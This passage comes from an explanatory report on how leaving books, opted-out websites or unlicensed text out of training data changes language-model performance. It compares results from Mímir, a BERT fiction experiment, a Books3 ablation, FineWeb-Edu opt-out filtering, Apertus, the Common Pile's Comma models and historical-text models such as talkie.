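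Results from another Norwegian model give some support to the first explanation but don't rule out the second. *NorEval* (2025), which presents the improved tests, compares two versions of a model called NorMistral-7B. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the version trained from scratch scored 25.4 for Norwegian-specific and world knowledge, and the version that started from Mistral's weights scored 38.7. Mistral 7B itself, with no extra Norwegian training, scored 43.5, so it had evidently learned much of this knowledge already, though not necessarily from books.

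### Norwegian idioms and the national quiz

Two of the Mímir tests come closer than the rest to measuring familiarity with a culture. In one, a model receives the beginning of a Norwegian idiom and has to complete it. The other consists of multiple-choice questions from quizzes by NRK, the national broadcaster. According to *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (2025), it has about 4,900 questions from more than 500 quizzes. One of them asks what the northern Norwegian word *læsta* means and offers friends, reading material, peace and quiet, or woollen socks. (They are socks.)

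In the project's ranking of the core models, "Norwegian language" combines the idiom test with tests of grammar and punctuation, and "world knowledge" combines the quiz with a set of questions about basic science. A rank of 1 is best.

| Core model | Norwegian language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extended, from scratch | 2 | 3 |
| Base, from scratch | 4 | 4 |
| Extended, from Mistral's weights | 1 | 2 |
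| Base, from Mistral's weights | 3 | 1 |

The models with access to the protected books and newspapers did better on Norwegian language from either starting point. On world knowledge, the extended collection helped only the model trained from scratch. (The library's commentary lists Norwegian language among the strengths of the base model that started from Mistral's weights, which its own ranking doesn't bear out.)

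Models plausibly learn idioms from published prose, since novelists and columnists use them far more often than encyclopedias do. The ranking can't confirm this, because it combines results on idioms and commas and compares whole collections. It also gives only the order of the models, so the gap between second and fourth place could be large or small. Knowing how sayings end is only a small part of knowing a culture, and neither test covers the characters in Ibsen's plays or the plot of a popular crime series.

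Mistral 7B, which beat both versions of NorMistral-7B on knowledge, scored only 23.4 on Norwegian language in *NorEval*, compared with 53.2 for the version trained from scratch and 59.2 for the version started from Mistral's weights. A model can evidently learn facts about Norway from text in other languages, but it needs a lot of Norwegian text to write the language properly.

### BERT with and without novels

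A smaller experiment by two literary scholars better isolates the effect of fiction. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) used BERT, a model Google developed in 2018. Unlike chatbot models, BERT fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides. Google originally trained it on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, many of them romances, thrillers and fantasies.

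Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, each on 2 billion words. They trained one only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels they had collected from Smashwords, a site for self-published books. The first model therefore had another 500 million words of Wikipedia in place of the novels. The researchers then hid words, one at a time, in articles and novels that were in neither model's training data.

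| Test text | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% of words correct (perplexity 5.6) | 63% (perplexity 6.6) |
| Novels | 54% (perplexity 10.8) | 66% (perplexity 5.3) |

Leaving out the novels therefore made the model twelve percentage points worse on fiction and two points better on Wikipedia. A researcher who tested only on encyclopedia articles would have concluded that removing novels improves a model.

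Even on Wikipedia, the model that had read novels was consistently better at predicting a couple of dozen words. Many of these are common in writing about people:

- pronouns, such as "you", "she", "him" and "them"
- verbs for thinking and talking, such as "know", "want", "say" and "asks"
- words for what might happen, such as "could" and "would"
- vague words, such as "something", "anything" and "nothing"

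The same model was worse at predicting names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie". Roland and So argue that pronouns require a model to keep track of who is who across a passage, and that fiction improved this ability. A simpler explanation is that novels contain far more examples of "you" and "she" than encyclopedia articles do, so the model was trained on more of them. The list also includes "scorer", "eldest" and the signs for euros and pounds, which have no obvious connection to keeping track of characters.

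The researchers also had the models generate text. The model trained only on Wikipedia wrote about elections, nesting birds and a hockey semi-final. About half of the other model's text contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. In one example, a speaker interrupts with "wait. our man died?", which Roland and So interpret as a character revising a belief. The model may equally have copied a familiar pattern of dialogue without representing anyone's beliefs.

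The same doubt applies to their last test. For each of fifty authors, they picked the passage from unseen novels that training on fiction had made most predictable. Every passage involved more than one character, and most came from a turning point in the story. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees her lover clench his jaw and understands that he wants to argue. A human reader would see this as an inference about another person's mind, but clenched jaws are so common in romance novels that a model could predict the words from repetition in its training data.

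The experiment is good evidence that a model learns something from novels that it doesn't learn from Wikipedia. It is weaker evidence about the effect of removing novels from a modern model's training data, which would still include web forum conversations, fan fiction and film scripts. Those also contain plenty of pronouns and dialogue, and none of them were in BERT's training data.

### Leaving out Books3

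*Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a way for models to handle longer texts, which requires some further training. That training used RedPajama, a public collection that no longer included Books3 after the copyright complaints, and the paper briefly analyzes what difference the absence of Books3 made.

They compared two existing methods for handling long texts, YaRN and CEPE, applied to Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. For each method, the further training included Books3 in one version and left it out in the other. The table gives each version's perplexity on texts of about 8,000 tokens.

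| Method | Test text | With Books3 | Without Books3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | Scientific papers | 2.96 | 3.30 | 11% |
| YaRN | Old books from Project Gutenberg | 6.02 | 6.59 | 9% |
| YaRN | Mathematical texts | 2.47 | 2.68 | 9% |
| CEPE | Scientific papers | 2.84 | 3.02 | 6% |
| CEPE | Old books from Project Gutenberg | 6.24 | 6.40 | 3% |
| CEPE | Mathematical texts | 2.33 | 2.43 | 4% |

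Perplexity was higher without Books3 in all 21 comparisons that Han and colleagues report, across text lengths from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They suggest the reason is that Books3 contains many well-structured and logical texts by expert writers, with less noise than other sources. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by replacing Books3 with an equal amount of carefully edited text from elsewhere.

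There is some reason to doubt that the books account for the whole difference. With CEPE, leaving out Books3 raised perplexity more on mathematical texts than on old books at every length. If the lack of long, well-written prose were the main cause, perplexity should have risen more on the old books. Han and colleagues ran CEPE without Books3 themselves, using its published code, and probably took the figures for the version with Books3 from earlier work. The two versions may therefore differ in other ways, such as the exact sample of text or the training settings. Training a version of their own method with Books3 would have allowed a better-controlled comparison, but there is no such version.

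Even a perfectly controlled version of the experiment would not have tested a model that had never been trained on Books3, because Meta had already used it in Llama 2's pretraining. The experiment concerns only whether the model is trained on those books again in a later, much shorter stage. The model could have retained its knowledge of their plots and characters in either case.

A rise in perplexity also does not correspond directly to a loss of ability. A model whose perplexity on novels rises from 6.02 to 6.59 has become slightly worse at predicting the next token. It might still answer every question about the story correctly, or it might have begun to confuse the characters. Han and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without Books3 on tests of story comprehension.

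### Social reasoning and stories

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested social reasoning or story understanding in comparable models trained with and without books or fiction. Elkins's argument that fiction teaches models about motives, secrets and misunderstandings has therefore not been tested directly.

The nearest result is for commonsense reasoning in the Mímir project. The extended model ranked one place above the base model when both were trained from scratch, and the two tied when both started from Mistral's weights. The questions concern everyday facts and logic more than human relationships. The comparison also combines the effects of newspapers, nonfiction and fiction, so the effect of fiction alone can't be estimated from it.

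A suitable experiment would train one model on data that includes fiction and another on data that replaces the fiction with histories and biographies of similar length. Both models would take tests such as the false-belief task from psychology. In a typical version, a girl puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. The model has to say where she will look when she comes back. In longer tests, the models could identify who knows a secret halfway through an unpublished novel. A third model, trained on old fiction but no modern fiction, would show whether novels by Austen and Proust can replace those still under copyright.

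The results would depend heavily on the choice of test. Psychologists have described the false-belief task in many papers and web pages, so a model might learn the usual answer there and pass without training on any novels. New stories would avoid this problem, but if they are long, small models may score close to guessing whether or not they were trained on novels, which would hide any effect of fiction. Larger models would be more informative, but training each one several times to rule out chance differences would cost far more than Mímir did.

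## Training without websites that opt out

Many news sites, journals and other websites now ask AI developers not to collect their pages. Researchers can look up these requests, then train one model on a large collection of web text and another on the same collection without those sites' pages. This comparison is cleaner than the experiments with books, although it concerns different material.

### robots.txt and older crawls

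Websites use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to collect their pages. According to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, the Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, when crawlers were beginning to index the internet. The file names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should avoid. A newspaper can allow Google's search crawler but disallow GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl.

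A crawler can ignore the file, which Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* as a request rather than an access control. They cite an experiment in which crawlers complied less often as the rules became stricter.

Removing the sites that opt out also leaves a great deal of copyrighted text in a collection. For example, a blogger who has never heard of robots.txt, the file sites use to turn away crawlers, normally holds the copyright in every post. A stricter policy would admit only licensed text. Removing these sites may also exclude text that is out of copyright, such as *Hamlet*, if it appears on a site that refuses all crawlers.

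Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt as it is on the day of the crawl. Collections of training text combine many crawls, some more than ten years old, and few sites refused AI crawlers before 2023. If Common Crawl copied a newspaper article in 2016, the article can still be in a collection today, even if the newspaper has since refused Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. To respect the newspaper's current wishes, a developer has to check its current robots.txt and delete the pages copied earlier.

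### The data compliance gap

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a filtered version of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. They removed the pages of sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, disallowed the crawlers of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This removed 8% of the collection's tokens. The sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and technology, or health.

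The data compliance gap is the score of a model trained on the full collection minus the score of one trained the same way without the opted-out pages. A positive gap means that the model does worse without them.

To measure the effect of opt-outs, Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Because the amount of training was the same, other educational web pages replaced the missing ones. The researchers also trained a third model to see what would happen if all news publishers opted out. For this model, they took the filtered collection and removed every page from 1,158 listed news publishers, which cut the remaining text by about 4%.

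| Benchmark | Score from guessing | All pages | Without opted-out sites | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy set | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| ARC, challenge set | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
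| Social IQA (people's motives and reactions) | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage from a novel) | About 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

The average was 0.3 points higher without the opted-out sites, but this is entirely due to Winogrande, where the first model scored only slightly better than guessing. Without that benchmark, the three models average 41.4, 41.1 and 41.4, so the first scores 0.3 points higher than the second. Fan and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of this size may well be due to chance. The third model did about as well as the first, even though the most text had been removed from its training data.

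All three models scored close to chance on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, so those benchmarks could hardly have shown a loss. Scores on the easy ARC questions and PIQA are more informative because they were well above chance, and they fell by about one point at most.

### News that other sites republish

Removing the news publishers also did not lower performance on two sets of questions that newspapers should help with, about facts that change over time and about political claims. Newspapers had produced a clear gain in the Norwegian experiment, but Norwegian has far less other text to replace them.

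Fan and colleagues attribute the result partly to republished articles. They searched both versions of FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a run of 50 words or tokens with a page from the *New York Times* website. These made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three-quarters of the original share remained. In one case, although the newspaper had opted out, a personal blog that had not opted out had reprinted an article about a quantum computing laboratory that Google was setting up with a corporation associated with NASA.

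For the health news site Medical Xpress, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. Most of the remaining matches were texts that Medical Xpress had taken from elsewhere, such as a Stanford press release and an Associated Press report.

These copies help explain the small loss, but they also limit what the experiment shows about copyright, because the filter removed websites rather than every copy of a work. If the *Times* could have every copy of its articles deleted, a model might lose more, although other substitute text would remain.

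### Tables, false claims and medicine

On Pinocchio, a benchmark of factual questions, the model trained without opted-out sites did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims deliberately altered to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical pages contain many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They did not test either explanation by restoring only those pages and retraining from scratch.

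However, the researchers also took models trained only on compliant text and gave them a final stage of training, in some versions adding back pages from opted-out news, medical, or mathematics and science sites. They did this at two scales, with totals of 100 billion and 1.7 trillion tokens. Adding pages late takes less computation than training each model from scratch, and it resembles a developer licensing material after most of the training is complete.

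Only the medical pages made a consistent difference. They came from sites such as WebMD, Healthline, BioMed Central and JAMA Network.

| Total training | Test | Compliant text only | With medical pages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| 100 billion tokens | Pinocchio health and science questions | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 61.4 | 63.0 |
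| 1.7 trillion tokens | Pinocchio health and science questions | 44.5 | 46.9 |

The gains after the longer training are small but probably real. On PubMedQA, adding news or mathematics pages changed the score by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the medical pages. The evidence from the Pinocchio questions is weaker because mathematics and science pages raised that score by 1.1 points.

Medicine may stand out partly because the medical sites supplied more text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites and about 1 billion from the news sites. Adding ten times as much news might have produced a gain there too. Fan and colleagues also say that their models were too small to test mathematical reasoning properly, so they could have missed a loss in that subject.

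### Copying and knowledge of the *New York Times*

Leaving out the opted-out sites reduced copying slightly. Fan and colleagues gave their models the first 256 tokens of *New York Times* articles and compared the models' output with the real continuation. The longest string shared by the two texts was on average 8% shorter for the model trained without opted-out sites. Neither model copied much, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the models' small size. Larger models memorize more readily, so leaving out the same articles might reduce copying more in a commercial model.

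The model also appeared to lose some knowledge. Its score on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the articles, written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 28.9% to 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Fan and colleagues conclude that complying with opt-outs makes a model lose some knowledge specific to the newspaper, but the evidence is weak because, with 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, as large as the difference between them.

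More training on other text also made up for the loss. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites scored 30.2%, higher than the model trained on 100 billion tokens with those sites. Adding the opted-out news back in the final stage of the longer training left the score almost unchanged, at 30.1%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8% of the questions correctly without being given the articles, so the questions may depend on the articles less than intended. GPT-4o may have trained on the articles or copies of them, or it may have worked out many answers from general knowledge. If it used general knowledge, a low score on this test partly indicates a weak model, not just the absence of a particular newspaper from its training data.

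### Larger models and fiction

It is hard to predict how the gap changes with model size. A larger model can learn rarer facts, including some found only on opted-out pages, so it can lose more knowledge when those pages are excluded. But developers usually train larger models on more text, which is more likely to include the same facts from other sources. With longer training, the benefit of medical pages on the health and science questions grew, but Fan and colleagues found the gap across Pinocchio as a whole less prominent.

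The experiment also had plenty of spare text. A developer that has already used all the good web pages it can find would have to replace the missing 8% with worse pages, repeat pages it already has, or train on less text. The experiment doesn't measure this disadvantage because its training budgets were equal.

The results are even less informative about novels. A classifier that selects educational pages will probably reject most short stories and fan fiction, so neither version of FineWeb-Edu is likely to contain much fiction. Scores did not fall on Lambada and Social IQA, the two benchmarks closest to story comprehension and social reasoning, which is to be expected if the opt-out filter removed mostly journalism, science and health advice.

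### Apertus

A Swiss public project applied the same filter to a much larger training run. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that supplied the most text. They removed pages that these files blocked AI crawlers from reading, even from crawls going back to 2013, and kept pages from sites whose files they could not find. The filter removed an estimated 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

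The table compares the models, before fine-tuning, with others of similar size. The knowledge average covers seven benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of regional knowledge. CulturalBench, one of the seven, tests knowledge of customs and daily life around the world.

| Model | General language understanding | Knowledge average | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
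| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 43.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 69.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 76.8 |

The smaller Apertus model did at least as well as the two models it was compared with on both averages. The larger one did about as well as Llama in general language understanding but scored about eight points lower in knowledge. This could mean that opt-outs harm large models more.

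A training problem is at least as likely an explanation. The 70B model scored only two points higher than the 8B model on knowledge, while the larger Llama model scored 13.5 points higher than the smaller one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the 70B model's peak learning rate too low. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights.

The developers did not train a second version of Apertus on the unfiltered collection, so no one can calculate its data compliance gap, meaning how much better it would have been with the missing pages. The models also differ from their rivals in that about 40% of their training text was in languages other than English. In addition, the developers used a method called Goldfish, which skips some tokens when calculating the loss so that the model is less likely to memorize whole passages. Apertus does show that a developer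 can respect opt-outs and still produce a competitive 8B model.

*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has had four million downloads, but that weaknesses on key tasks make it less competitive. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026, and the Swiss AI Initiative still lists respect for opt-outs among its methods.

### Opt-outs in 2026

Estimates of how many sites now opt out depend heavily on which sites are counted. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found that, among the 10,000 most popular sites, 17.8% of those with a readable robots.txt refused CCBot on November 25, and 16.8% refused GPTBot. Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) found that 29.3% of its US sample refused at least one training crawler, compared with 13.2% in Canada. Mehri and colleagues put the figure at 3.2% for 569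 young software and finance companies, which generally want people to find their websites.

Estimates of how many sites opt out also depend on the counting method. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites refused GPTBot, but that figure included 715 sites that blocked access to their robots.txt, which it had counted as refusing every crawler and later excluded.

These figures don't show what share of text a developer would lose, since one newspaper may publish more text than a thousand small company sites. The 2024 audit described in *terms.txt* (2026) measured text and found that, in April 2024, opt-outs covered just over 5% of the tokens in three large web collections, but more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites. A year earlier, there had been almost no opt-outs. Opt-outs may therefore affect a model's knowledge of recent events more than its knowledge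 of school science.

No one appears to have remeasured the data compliance gap using 2026 opt-outs. It could be larger now if many sites that republish news have also opted out.

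## Models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text

Respecting opt-outs removes only the sites that object. A stricter developer can train only on text that is in the public domain or openly licensed, meaning that its owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This rule excludes nearly all modern novels and most journalism, as well as many blogs, tutorials and hobby sites whose owners have never objected.

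### What the Common Pile contains

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, mostly in English, from 30 sources. They excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations, and sources such as YouTube Commons, where they could not be confident that the person granting the licence owned the text.

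After cleaning the collection and removing duplicates, they weighted the sources by quality. They repeated the sources they rated highly up to six times to reach a trillion tokens, and used only a quarter of the text from US patents.

| Kind of text | Approximate share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Research papers | 34% |
| Computer code and discussions among programmers | 20% |
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer sites) | 13% |
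| Wikipedia and other wikis | 10% |
| Web pages with Creative Commons licences | 9% |
| Patents, court rulings and government documents | 9% |
| Old books | 2% |
| Open textbooks and academic books | 2% |
| Everything else | 1% |

Kandpal and colleagues compiled the collection in late 2024, when American copyright had expired on books published before 1929, so it can include *The Great Gatsby* (1925) but not *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). The limit moves forward by a year every January. The collection's news comes from 20 openly licensed outlets, such as Global Voices and Meduza, and makes up about 0.04% of the mixture.

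However, about half of the collection's original eight terabytes dates from 2020 or later. The collection also has plenty of substitute text about the novels it excludes, since Wikipedia is openly licensed and the other wikis probably include some fan wikis.

### The controlled comparison

Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of seven collections, keeping the architecture and nearly all the training settings the same. Three of the collections contain unlicensed text: the Pile; OSCAR, a lightly filtered web collection; and FineWeb, the larger web collection that FineWeb-Edu comes from.

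| Training text | MMLU | ARC | OpenBookQA | Social IQA | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 33 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| **Openly licensed** | | | | | | | |
| Common Pile | 29.5 | 38.0 | 32.4 | 39.4 | 29.6 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 34.2 | 30.2 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.1 | 27.4 | 38.5 | 27.7 | 33.8 | 59.4 |
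| KL3M | 26.3 | 31.8 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 58.2 |
| **Partly unlicensed** | | | | | | | |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 37.0 | 28.6 | 38.2 | 31.5 | 35.8 | 66.8 |
| OSCAR | 27.6 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 40.3 | 33.6 | 48.2 | 73.4 |

The Common Pile model tied with the FineWeb model on ARC and beat it by 0.4 points on MMLU, where every model scored within five points of guessing. It fell behind on the commonsense tests, by 8.3 points on HellaSwag, 7.6 on PIQA and 4.0 on CommonsenseQA. The two models differed by less than one point on Social IQA, a test of social reasoning.

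FineWeb consists of web pages, so its lead on HellaSwag and PIQA must come mainly from web text. The Pile originally contained Books3, which includes thousands of pirated novels. Kandpal and colleagues write that the Common Pile model did significantly worse than the Pile model on all three commonsense tests, but their figures show the Common Pile model four points ahead on HellaSwag. If their copy of the Pile still included Books3, the novels did not give the Pile model an advantage on this test.

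### Other open collections

The openly licensed collections also differ greatly from one another. On HellaSwag, the ten-point gap between the Common Pile and KL3M is larger than the gap between FineWeb and the Common Pile. KL3M excludes text under licences that require people to share adaptations on the same terms, which rules out Wikipedia. It consists almost entirely of government documents, so a model trained on it learns little about everyday tasks such as washing a dog.

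*Common Corpus* (2025) presents a collection about as large as the Common Pile, but with much less English because it covers many more languages. This probably partly explains why models trained on it score lower on English tests. Its licensing is also less certain, since it does not keep full licence information for every document.

Open text in other languages can be much older. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) started with the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus, kept 70 billion after applying stricter rules on licensing and quality, and then added other sources to reach about 155 billion. Newspapers, almost all from historical archives, make up 47% of the total, one collection of public-domain literature makes up 32%, and German Wikipedia makes up only 2%. A German model trained on this collection would have far less substitute text about modern books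 and films than an English model trained on the Common Pile.

### The Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, each with 7 billion weights, one on 1 trillion tokens of the Common Pile mixture and the other on 2 trillion. They compared these Comma models with others of the same size that had the same amount of training, including Meta's first two Llama models, whose training data included Books3. They also tested Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to show what much longer training can achieve.

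| Benchmark | Llama 1 (1 trillion tokens) | Comma (1 trillion) | Llama 2 (2 trillion) | Comma (2 trillion) | Qwen3 8B (36 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 77.0 |
| ARC, easy set | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 74.5 |
| ARC, challenge set | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 57.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75.4 | 75.7 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2 | 47.0 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 50.8 |
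| Social IQA | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 52.3 | 55.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8 | 59.4 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 | 94.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 27.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| Average | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 71.3 |

Both Comma models have a higher average than the corresponding Llama model, but only because of the two programming tests. Without them, Llama 1 leads the first Comma model by 59.9 to 58.9, and Llama 2 leads the second by 62.1 to 60.6. These gaps are still small given that the Comma models were trained without any unlicensed text.

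The loss on HellaSwag is much larger, at 13.6 points for the first Comma model and 11.8 for the second. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Kandpal and colleagues repeated the shorter training run twice with different settings, and the HellaSwag scores stayed between 60.8 and 62.9. The five models they tested that had trained on a trillion tokens of partly unlicensed text scored between 70.3 and 77.6. (The result for the ARC challenge set is less stable: the three runs ranged from 45.2 to 50.8, so Comma's lead over Llama 1 there may be partly luck.)

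More training on ordinary web text doesn't seem to raise HellaSwag scores much either. Qwen3 had 36 times as much training as Llama 1 and scored 42 points higher on MMLU, but less than one point higher on HellaSwag. The Comma models apparently lack a kind of text that Llama 1 already had enough of.

The evidence for a general loss of common sense is weaker. The second Comma model was slightly ahead of Llama 2 on CommonsenseQA, and both Comma models were slightly ahead on Social IQA. The consistent losses were on HellaSwag and PIQA, which mostly concern everyday activities and handling objects.

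A smaller successor, TinyComma, has 1.8 billion weights and was trained on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that it was the best openly licensed model of its size but performed worse than the 7-billion-weight Comma models and the models trained on unlicensed text.

### Possible causes of the gap

Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile lacks material relevant to HellaSwag. They cite research which found that HellaSwag scores depend most on how well the training data covers areas such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the collection. This fits the pattern of scores, since research papers and patents seldom describe everyday activities like waxing skis.

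One of their experiments gives the idea some support. Openly licensed datasets of questions, conversations and other tasks make up about 0.5% of the mixture. When the researchers trained another small model without them, its HellaSwag score fell from 39.9 to 37.6 and its PIQA score from 65.8 to 63.8. An effect this large from so little text suggests that a modest amount of suitable material could close much of the gap. However, the datasets may have helped by giving the model practice at answering questions rather than by teaching it about daily life. Adding openly licensed hobby blogs would have been a more direct test.

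Repetition could also have hurt the Comma models. For the longer run, Kandpal and colleagues used the same mixture about twice, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times. They say a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would probably have done better. Repetition is unlikely to be the main cause of the HellaSwag gap, though, because the gap also appeared in the small experiment, which used less than 3% as many tokens as the shorter Comma run.

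The effect of removing copyrighted text is harder to isolate here, because limiting the training data to public-domain and openly licensed text also changes its subjects, age and style. The Common Pile model probably trained on fewer modern novels than the FineWeb model, but also on fewer football reports and cake recipes, and on far more code. A lower score on HellaSwag could come from any of these differences.

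### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers select text by date alone, which excludes modern science, code and Wikipedia as well as modern books. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They used the same architecture and amount of computation to train a "modern twin" on FineWeb.

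The twin scored higher on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, so a model can learn a good deal of ordinary language without any modern text.

Poor transcription probably explains some of the remaining gap. Software transcribed most of the old pages from scans and made many errors. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional computer transcriptions as from human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A model trained on clean copies of old books would therefore probably learn more than Talkie did.

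According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers released the twin for controlled comparisons. The pair could therefore help test Elkins's suggestion that old fiction may not fully replace modern fiction. However, any difference in how well the two models understand stories might come from other parts of the training data, since talkie's data also includes newspapers, patents and court rulings, not just novels.

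In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) provide a useful check on what HellaSwag measures. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7 billion weights and was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They removed HellaSwag questions that required modern knowledge, leaving questions about fairly timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. They had Claude rewrite these in the style of the 1800s, which produced 2,048 questions.

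| Model | Original HellaSwag | Timeless topics only | Rewritten in an older style |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie (text to 1930) | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (text to 2019) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (text to 2025) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics made little difference to any model. Changing the style lowered the modern models' scores by 7 to 12 points and raised TypewriterLM's by about 4. A low HellaSwag score can therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with the writing style. This may also be true of the Comma models, which trained mostly on formal and technical prose, but Luo and colleagues did not test them on the rewritten questions.

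Luo and colleagues tested what the historical models knew about events after their cutoffs. They took descriptions of events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked each model to explain what happened and give the year. Talkie's fine-tuned version correctly answered 34.5% of the questions about events before its cutoff and none of those about later events. When answers without the right year were accepted, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. The better of TypewriterLM's two fine-tuned versions correctly answered 6.2% of the questions about events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those about later events when the right year was required.

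The few correct answers about later events came at least partly from misdated training text. For example, TypewriterLM answered correctly about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the filter dated journals by their first volume, which let in issues that some journals founded before 1913 had published decades later.

The near-total ignorance of later events is much more severe than anything that would follow from removing copyrighted novels. A cutoff date removes a novel and every review, news story and encyclopedia article about it, whereas the Common Pile excludes the novel but keeps the Wikipedia article. The test covers only historical events, but a model with no text from after 1930 would presumably know almost nothing about later novels, films or songs either.

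Researchers have built similar models in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model for studying knowledge cutoffs.

### Synthetic text as a way back in

Synthetic text, written by a language model, could restore some of what an open collection lacks. Suppose a developer asks a model trained on thousands of modern novels to write ten thousand arguments between siblings. The arguments may not copy a sentence from any novel, but they may contain patterns of dialogue the model learned from the novels. A new model trained on the arguments could then learn those patterns too.

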